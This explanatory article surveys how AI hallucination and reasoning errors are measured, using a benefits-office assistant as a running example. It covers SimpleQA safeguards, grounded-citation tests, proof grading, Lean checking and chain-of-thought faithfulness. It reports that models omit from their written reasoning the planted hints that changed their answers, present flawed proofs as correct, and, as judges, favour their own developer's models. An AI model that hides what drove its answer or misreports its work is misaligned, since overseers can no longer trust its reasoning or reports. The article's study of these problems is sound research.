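With the safeguard, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two responses agreed. If they did, the first response became the answer. Otherwise, the answer became "I don't know". The table gives mean scores per question without the safeguard and then with it.

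| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

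The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the safeguard lowers for every model. A developer who follows an accuracy leaderboard would leave the safeguard out, even though it cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every score.

The safeguard also helped when the researchers tried penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. The researchers had in effect instructed them to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right at the lower penalty, or 90% at the higher one. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but they still overestimated what they knew.

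The gains in the no-penalty column do not show that the original safeguard raises accuracy. Abstaining cannot improve the score when errors carry no penalty, so for that condition the researchers replaced the safeguard with a prompt that picked the better of the two responses. Part of the improvement over ordinary accuracy therefore comes from a different procedure. This is consistent with their argument, since developers can only know which procedure to use if the scoring rule is stated.

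Stating the rule also changed how GPT-5-mini compared with o4-mini. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini's caution makes it the safer choice for a benefits office, but a single sentence in a prompt can remove that caution.

Real users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with unstated rules are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model that handles stated penalties well may still misjudge the stakes when a woman asks only whether she qualifies.

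### Answers checked against supplied documents

If the office gives its assistant the current rules, a tester can check for groundedness instead of recall. The model receives one or more documents with a question or a request for a summary, and a judge decides whether the documents support the reply. Groundedness is easier to automate than checking truth because the judge needs no outside knowledge. However, an assistant that was given last year's leaflet passes if it repeats the leaflet accurately, even if the rules have since changed.

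The software company Vectara runs a well-known test of this kind, in which a model summarises a document and a trained classifier checks the summary for unsupported content. According to Voss, the July 2026 update showed rates of unsupported content of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for Mistral and 7% for GPT-5.4. These figures are only a rough indication, because they are second-hand and "Mistral" could mean any of that company's many models. Summarising is also an easy case, because everything the model needs is in one document.

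Tests on professional documents are harder, and they differ in what information the judge gets. GDP.pdf, which Surge AI designed and Artificial Analysis also runs, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of PDF files. Experts set 1,275 criteria for the answers, and the judge checks them one at a time. The judge gets the task, the answer and the criterion, but not the PDF. It can therefore detect that a required figure is missing, but not that the answer contains an invented detail that no criterion mentions.

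Artificial Analysis' version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey closes that gap. It has 120 legal tasks, and three judges grade the finished documents. The test also compares each document with the source files, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. This rule is sensible for a legal brief, where one invented case can discredit the rest, but it makes the result depend on what the judges consider material.

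Citations create a similar problem. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, the instructions tell the judge not to fail a citation just because it cannot open the source. The judge checks whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, so an invented reference can pass this check.

NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which automated checks, or probes, compare each cited claim with a trusted collection of documents and record a verdict with reasons. One probe tests whether the source supports the claim, another whether the claim leaves out something important in the source, and a third whether the source is strong enough evidence for the claim.

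If the assistant cites the rules for the sentence "You qualify if you earn $3,000 or less", the claim might pass the test for support because the rules contain that figure. It should fail the test for completeness, because the figure applies only to a household of three. NIST has published the design and the software but no scores, and the probes rely on a model judge.

### Long answers split into claims

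A long answer can be mostly right, so a single right-or-wrong grade hides how much of it is accurate. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) uses a language model to split biographies into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then checks each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

Suppose the benefits assistant tells the woman that the income limit for a household of three is $3,000, that she earns $3,200, that she does not qualify and that she has 30 days to appeal. If the rules allow 60 days, three of the four claims are correct and the score is 75%. A test that checked only the decision would pass the reply, even though the wrong deadline could cause her to miss her chance to appeal.

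Splitting a response into claims introduces errors. The claim "the limit is $3,000" is impossible to check without the words "for a household of three". Every claim also counts equally, so a wrong appeal deadline lowers the score no more than a wrong opening hour. And a model can raise its share of supported claims by saying very little.

Precision, P, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Because a reply can score well on precision by saying very little, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) combines it with recall, R. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number a user would want, up to a maximum of 1. The combined score is 2PR/(P + R). If K is 6, the assistant's reply has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 3/6, which gives a score of 0.6. A reply with one correct claim has perfect precision but scores only about 0.29. The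 weakness of this score is that it depends on K, which somebody has to choose.

One automated checker sends search queries to Google and uses a language model to judge whether the results support each claim. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims. Its developers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 76. Agreement with human annotators is therefore an imperfect measure of a checker's accuracy, because the annotators were often wrong when the two disagreed. The checker will also confirm a common falsehood if the search results repeat it.

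### Conversations of several turns

Most of these tests stop after one reply, although people usually ask follow-up questions. HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and follows each with more questions. The model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge then searches the web for the cited material, retrieves what it finds, including full PDF files, and decides whether the source exists and supports what the model wrote.

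The best system in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search. Search reduced citations of nonexistent references more than citations of real sources that did not support the claim, because a model can find the right page and still misreport it.

These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. HalluHard counts a claim as a failure if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, and its questions come from areas where models are known to struggle. The judge can also make mistakes, such as when a source is behind a paywall or the search doesn't find it. Later turns depend on earlier ones, so one invented case can produce several errors. Newer models outperform those in the paper, and its figures are most useful for showing how much search helps.

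### Stated confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model warns that it may be wrong. Some tests therefore ask for a confidence figure with each answer and measure its calibration. The usual method sorts answers into groups by stated confidence. Within each group, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

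Calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |confidence_g − accuracy_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 400 with 50% confidence, of which 50% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70%, which means that most of their answers were wrong but nearly all were given with high confidence.

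A model can have a low calibration error and still produce many falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but always states 0% has an error of 100%. Even when a model states low confidence, many users will read only the answer.

Artificial Analysis combines accuracy and confidence in its Decision Score, for models that choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. If p is the probability of the chosen option, and c is 1 when that option is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

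Score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

With 90% confidence, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. With 50% confidence, the scores are 87.5 and 37.5, so a wrong answer lowers the score less when the model is unsure.

The formula can be explained with an office that accepts the model's answer when p is above a threshold t and otherwise passes the case to a member of staff. A right answer gains 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and a referral counts as zero. These values correspond to an error penalty of t/(1 − t), as in an open rubric. The average payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is pc − p²/2, and the Decision Score is 50 plus 100 times that average. The score therefore suits a tester who doesn't know how serious errors will be, but it requires a probability for each option, which free text does not provide.

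### Comparing sampled answers

All the tests so far need a reference answer or a source, which an office rarely has for a new question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) proposes a method that needs neither. The method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ.

A language model first groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "$3,000" and "three thousand dollars a month" count as the same. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is:

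H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the income limit ten times, giving $3,000 seven times, $3,500 twice and $2,500 once. The entropy is about 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The office could set a threshold and send questions above it to a staff member.

Grouping by meaning was the main advance over earlier methods, which could count differences in wording as uncertainty. But the method detects only random error, where the model has no settled answer and its responses vary by chance. If the model has learned a wrong limit of $3,500 in training, all ten answers will be $3,500 and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors.

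Kalai and colleagues' safeguard is a simpler version of the same idea, with two answers instead of ten, and their results indicate how many errors it misses. For each model, the difference between the first two columns of scores is the share of questions it got wrong. The safeguard missed about a third of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the share of wrong answers only from 30% to 20%, so it missed two-thirds of the errors. In some of these cases, the two answers may have differed and the model failed to detect the difference, or two guesses may have happened to match. More samples would catch some of these errors, but if the model repeats a falsehood every time, the office can detect it only by checking the answer against the actual rules.

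## Reasoning steps that do not support the answer

Even with the correct figures for the income limit and the woman's income, an assistant still has to derive a decision from them. A step in an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements it relies on are true. An argument is sound if all its steps are valid and its premises, the statements it starts from, are true. A sound argument always reaches a true answer, but an unsound one can also reach a true answer by luck.

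The steps can therefore be valid or invalid whether the answer is right or wrong. The table gives four possible replies to the woman, whose household of three earns $3,200.

| | All steps valid | One step invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (no) | Households of three qualify up to $3,000. You earn $3,200. You do not qualify. | Households of three qualify up to $3,000. Most families with two children earn more than that. You do not qualify. |
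| Wrong answer (yes) | Households of three qualify up to $3,500. You earn $3,200. You qualify. | Households of three qualify up to $3,000. You earn $3,200, which is less. You qualify. |

The reasoning in the reply at the bottom left is correct but starts from a false limit, so the failure is factual. The failure in the reply at the top right is harder to catch, because the reply will pass a test that checks only the decision. A separate question is whether an assistant's written steps actually produced its answer.

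Most of the research uses mathematics, where a step either follows or doesn't. Advice on benefits also includes steps that only make a conclusion likely, such as estimating next month's income from this month's payslip. The strict definition doesn't cover these steps.

### Common errors and how they spread

The benefits assistant could make an invalid inference by reading "qualifies only if it earns $3,000 or less" to mean that every household within the limit qualifies, when the rules may set other conditions too. It could drop a condition by applying the limit for three people to a household of two. It could make an arithmetic error, adding wages of $2,400 to $800 from a second job and getting $2,200. It could base the decision on an unproved claim, for example that the office ignores second jobs. It could also use irrelevant information by subtracting the $300 the woman says she spent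 on car repairs from her income, although the rule counts only what she earns.

An early error affects the tokens generated after it. Once the model has written the incorrect "$2,200", it can validly conclude that the income is below $3,000 and that the woman qualifies. Only one step is wrong, and a reader can't detect the error from the final sentence alone.

An error can spread even when the model can recognise it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023), models often gave a wrong answer, for example about whether a number is prime, and then made false statements to justify it. When the researchers presented those statements separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Newer reasoning models often recheck earlier steps, which catches some errors before they reach the answer.

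### Grading each step

The most direct way to measure faulty reasoning is to judge every step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers then trained one model to score steps and another to predict only whether the final answer was right. Using the step scorer to choose among many candidate solutions solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% using the other model.

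Grading each reasoning step shows where an argument went wrong, which helps people fix the system. But it can miss a step that the model left out, and a series of valid steps may answer a different question from the one the user asked. Labeling the steps is also expensive, and graders have to decide what counts as one step.

*ProofGap* (2026) replaces the human label with a computer check. It turns single steps of written solutions into small theorems, which models must prove in a formal language, and compares their success on 280 such steps with their success on the 280 complete exercises. This tests whether a model can justify a step that someone else chose, not whether it can find the right steps itself.

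*A Formal Framework for Evaluating Reasoning Integrity in Language Models* (2026) proposes another score, which needs no labels. It measures how far a run's steps diverge from those of a reference run and penalizes long-winded reasoning. Because the reference run comes from the same model, the score measures consistency more than validity, and a model that makes the same invalid step every time would score well.

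### Grading whole proofs

A grader can give a proof a low mark even when its conclusion is correct, because the steps have to establish that conclusion. In early 2025, reasoning models rivalled top human competitors in contests that grade only the final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs.

Eleven models attempted each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students, four times. Two experts graded each proof out of seven points against a marking scheme. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven models received full marks.

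The most common errors were in the logic, and some models skipped essential steps as "trivial". Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held for all numbers. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number worked, then gave only the number 2 as its answer. The researchers blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. Nearly all the solutions were presented as correct, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

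A year later, much the same team graded proofs from the 2026 contest. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) compared these results with the models' average scores on contests where only the answer is marked.

| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
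| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The two columns use different problems, so the difference between them does not measure how often the models reason badly. The order of the models is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on final answers but scored 21 points lower on proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fourth on final answers but last on proofs. Small differences mean little because there are only six proof problems, and failing one lowers a model's score by almost 17 points. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be explained by the small number of problems.

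*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison, because each of its research-level problems asks for a proof and many add follow-up questions with short answers. The problem's author grades the proof from 0 to 3. In results updated in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the short answers but gave complete proofs for an estimated 49% of problems. The first figure covers 40 problems and the second 62, with some grades filled in by a statistical model. Short-answer scores and proof grades had a correlation of 0.51, so the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the grades (0.51² ≈ 0.26).

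Many of the flawed proofs contained a single mistake, such as an added assumption that made the problem much easier. The models often presented the assumption as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so a user who compared their answers could take a shared error as confirmation.

Expert grades are not exact either. When Schmitt and colleagues had several experts grade the same solutions, the experts gave identical scores 56% of the time and came within one point of each other 90% of the time. Marking rules also differ. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives seven points for a complete argument and none if any essential step lacks a proof. Under that rule, Claude Fable 5 still completed all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu also earned full marks in that contest, according to The Standard's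 *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

AI systems are more likely to fail on research problems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems from its contributors' own work whose proofs they have not made public. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that in the second batch, in June 2026, the best system got six or seven of ten problems essentially right and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs were on the borderline between needing minor repairs and being wrong.

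Thirty experts graded the third-batch submissions in October 2026. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an openly incomplete proof scored zero for correctness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct proofs for the system ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit proofs for five of the ten problems, so three of its five submissions were correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

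### Model judges

Expert grading is slow, so many researchers use a model as the judge. This worked badly in 2025, when Petrov and colleagues gave model judges the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini still awarded its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts had awarded them 0.9. A judge can also favour models from the same developer. The grades from OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the experts' overall, but it gave proofs from OpenAI models 41% more points than they would have received if it had treated them like proofs from other models.

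Model judges have improved since then. On the 2026 USAMO proofs, GPT-5.4's grades nearly matched those of the human reviewers. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, while the reviewers gave them 47%. Dekoninck and colleagues used three judges and took the lowest score, because model judges tend to score proofs too high.

Planting errors in correct proofs shows more precisely what a judge misses, because the tester knows where the errors are. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed solutions this way in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two experts reached 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models. Grading is difficult partly because one gap in a fundamental step can cancel the credit for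 everything built on it, so a judge has to work out how much of the proof the gap affects. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

More judges help only if they make different mistakes. During its search, NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested this rule on 300 proofs, using three separate models to decide which were correct. The rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81% of the right ones. Requiring full marks in only 14 of the 16 judgments accepted 17% of the wrong proofs and rejected 59% of the right ones. A strict rule suits a system that can keep searching, but a benefits office that used such a rule would send most correct decisions to its staff for review.

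At the contest, official graders gave the system 30 points, and both sets of model judges gave it about 32. The model judges gave credit for proofs of two problems that earned one point each from the official graders. In the later test, one proof received full marks in every judgment even though a counterexample disproved its result.

A judge can also miss that a good proof addresses the wrong problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore begins with a separate check that the proof addresses the assigned problem.

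### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Another kind of test is to alter a problem and check whether the answer changes only when it should. If the woman's income drops from $3,200 to $2,900, the assistant's decision should change, but mentioning her car repairs should make no difference. An assistant that relies on a remembered answer or on surface features will often get one of these cases wrong.

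*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), from researchers at Apple, turned 100 school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o lost only 0.3 percentage points. A second test added an irrelevant clause that sounded relevant. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Scores on this test fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and more than 65 for the worst-affected model.

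The researchers concluded that the models matched patterns from training instead of reasoning logically. In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied that for most models, the drop in accuracy when the numbers changed could be due to chance. They added that the new numbers were often larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. These objections do not explain the much larger drops caused by the irrelevant clause, but some models may have treated the clause as relevant because school problems rarely contain useless information.

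These results are for models from 2024. In a more recent test, BrokenArXiv, Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to try to prove false statements. Early versions of the test altered true results from recent papers to make them false, while versions since August 2026 use earlier claims that a new paper has refuted. A model scores nothing for claiming a proof, one point for changing the statement without noting the change, two for reporting that it has no proof and three for pointing out that the statement is false. A model that always reported having no proof would score 66.7%.

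| Model, October 2026 | Final answers | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5 but did far worse on false statements, and a model that never attempted a proof would have beaten it. The best models have improved sharply in this respect. GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in its 168 responses to the August statements. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not find a proof in the other 91.

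Any claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong, so the judge in this test doesn't have to follow the mathematics. This makes unsupported arguments easy to detect, but the test can't assess arguments for true conclusions. Changing the numbers can also miss faulty reasoning, because an invalid method will pass if it gives the right answer for every version, like an unfair rule that happens to fit all the test households.

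### Formal proof checking

A formal proof checker verifies the steps of a proof without relying on a judge's opinion. Lean, the most widely used checker in this research, is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The kernel therefore rejects a proof that contains an invalid inference or an arithmetic slip. Lean requires the author to mark any gap in the proof, and a grader can search for the marker.

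Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the rule that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for any two non-negative numbers. If a model states the rule only for numbers of at least 1, Lean will accept a correct proof of it, although the result does not cover pairs that include a number below 1. Notation can also change a statement's meaning. In some expressions Lean treats 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so an author who writes 12^(1/7) for the seventh root of 12 may get 12⁰, or 1.

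The benefits rule could go wrong in the same way. If a programmer formalised it as "a household qualifies if it earns $3,000 or less" and left out household size, Lean could confirm that a couple earning $2,900 qualifies, even if the limit for two people is below $2,900. The decision would then be wrong even though every step was valid.

Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten target theorems in a project on faster methods of multiplying whole numbers. The project's website marked five as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases with fixed numbers. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none helped prove the open target. One person carried out the audit, and another might have classified some of the results differently.

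Checking a formal statement against a description in ordinary language again requires judgment. Mickus and Petkevičius cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, when it judged that a result had been formalised, was wrong 17.9% of the time because the formal statement was weaker than the result. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that had been formalised.

The problem is smaller if a trusted formal statement already exists. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, uses two programs to compare each submission's statement and definitions with a reference and to recheck the proof. It counts only formal proofs, because a guess on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. *Magenta* (2026) addresses a different mismatch. After Lean accepts a proof, a model judge checks whether the proof covers the whole written solution, because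 a reader may rely on a step the formal proof left out.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, another paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al.), claimed to find a limit on what reasoning models could do. It used puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time, and a simulator checked every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

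Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles, and reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely. As puzzles approached that size, reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the tests were at fault. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves, more than a model's output limit allowed it to write. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river. Some versions had no solution, yet the researchers counted models as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one that worked. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained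 mistakes, but the point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments. Models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Eight disks take 255 moves, so the output limit cannot explain that result.

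The original paper therefore found a real weakness but drew too broad a conclusion from it. A model that writes a correct program knows the method, but it can still make a mistake when writing out hundreds of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has only a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) showed that this weakness is not a fixed limit. Its method split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, took a vote among several model outputs on each one, and completed more than a million moves without an error. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result is evidence about execution, not about finding a method.

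### What machine-checked proofs settle

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, developed with Claude, is about 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody had to read every line to confirm it. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, the reviewers compared the statement and its definitions with the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and ran independent checkers over the whole proof. An odd intermediate result cannot make the final theorem false if Lean's kernel accepts every step and the statement is the right one.

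The proof shows that work with a language model can produce new, valid arguments of great length and difficulty. Such systems can do more than imitate the appearance of a proof or recombine solutions they have seen.

A machine-checked proof does not show how often a model's reasoning is valid when nothing checks it. A system with a proof checker can discard failed attempts and lose only computing time. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the checker will identify it, and the published proof will not show the 999 failures. The woman at the welfare office gets a single reply that no proof checker has verified.

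Success rates on fixed sets of problems are closer to her situation because they include the failures. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47% of 53 recent research results that Dekoninck and colleagues had already stated in Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 36%. These problems are much harder than comparing two incomes, so the rates don't estimate how often models make errors in benefits advice, but they do show that a model can produce a spectacular proof and still fail often.

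A welfare office can still use part of the method. Its programmers can write the eligibility rule as ordinary code and use the model only to extract the household size and income from the woman's message. The code will then compare the figures correctly every time, but the office has to check that the code implements the rule correctly and that the model has extracted the right facts.

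## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A chain of thought can consist entirely of valid steps and still not be what determined the answer. Suppose a caseworker has written in the woman's file that she looks ineligible, and the assistant's chain of thought validly compares her income with the limit and concludes that she is. Suppose also that when the caseworker's note is changed to say she looks eligible, the assistant leaves out her second job and concludes that she is eligible. The note then determined the answer both times, and a chain of thought that never mentions it is unfaithful.

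A reader can find an invalid step in the text itself, but a tester usually has to compare several runs to detect unfaithfulness. The two faults can occur separately. An assistant that writes out a wrong sum of the woman's wages and approves her because of it has reasoned invalidly but faithfully. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts both steps built to justify a predetermined answer and a chain of reasoning whose logic breaks as unfaithful. The distinction is useful because a calculator would fix the sum but would not stop the assistant from following the note.

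### Planting a hint

In the most common test, the tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the tester checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that a model's written reasoning may not have produced its answer. Before asking a question, the researchers gave the model worked examples that biased it towards one answer. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model gave the answer the examples favoured, but its written reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention the examples.

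Hints that change an answer appear more often in the written reasoning of reasoning models than in that of ordinary models, but they are still usually left out. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) marked the correct options in the example questions with a black square, then put a square beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. When an answer switched to the marked option, the written reasoning mentioned the square 3% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best ordinary model, and 17%, 25% and 35% of the time for the reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google.

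Anthropic ran a larger hint experiment in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of one in four switched answers. The site's Japanese edition gives 39% for DeepSeek R1 and adds that Claude's chains of thought were about 1.4 times longer when they left out the hint. These often worked through the options one by one, so brevity does not explain the omission. Second-hand accounts of the experiment differ, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the rate of mentioning the hint as less than 20%.

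### Answers that would have changed anyway

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions and 200 answers switch to the planted hint. The chain of thought mentions the hint in 60 of them, so the disclosure rate is 60/200, or 30%. But models sample their answers, and some of the 200 would have switched without any hint. To estimate how many, the tester repeats the questions without the hint and counts the answers that move to the same option. If 40 do, the hint caused only about 160 of the switches:

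Corrected disclosure rate = 60 / (200 − 40) = 37.5%

This assumes that the hint changed all 60 answers in which the model mentions it. But a model may also mention a hint that made no difference. If the model mentions the hint as often in the 40 chance switches as in the others, those 40 account for 12 of the 60 mentions, and the rate is 48/160, or 30% again. If it mentions the hint in all 40, the rate is 20/160, or 12.5%.

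The number of right answers to subtract for chance can be large. Anthropic's first version of the test gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a clue to the right answer on questions it had previously got wrong, and treated a right answer as a sign that the model had used the clue. The evaluation group METR checked this assumption in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by running the same model twice on 198 science questions without a clue. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 (31%) right the second time. Anthropic's later work corrects for guessing by assuming that every option is equally likely, but METR points out that a model may already have ruled some options out.

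The disclosure rate also depends on the kind of hint. According to METR, Anthropic's original test found a rate of 60% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 0% when it was a piece of grading code. An average over several kinds of hint therefore depends heavily on which ones the tester chose.

### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the reasoning. If the assistant gives the same answer when they cut off its chain of thought after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not determine the answer.

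Lanham and colleagues tried this on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, cut each one short after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer each time. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, so a score near zero means the reasoning made little difference to the answer.

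| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra questions and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer immediately. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers without making them more accurate. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the gains did not come from extra computing time alone.

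On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objected that the study had tested only one family of models. The measure also depends on ability, because a model that can answer correctly without reasoning is unlikely to change its answer.

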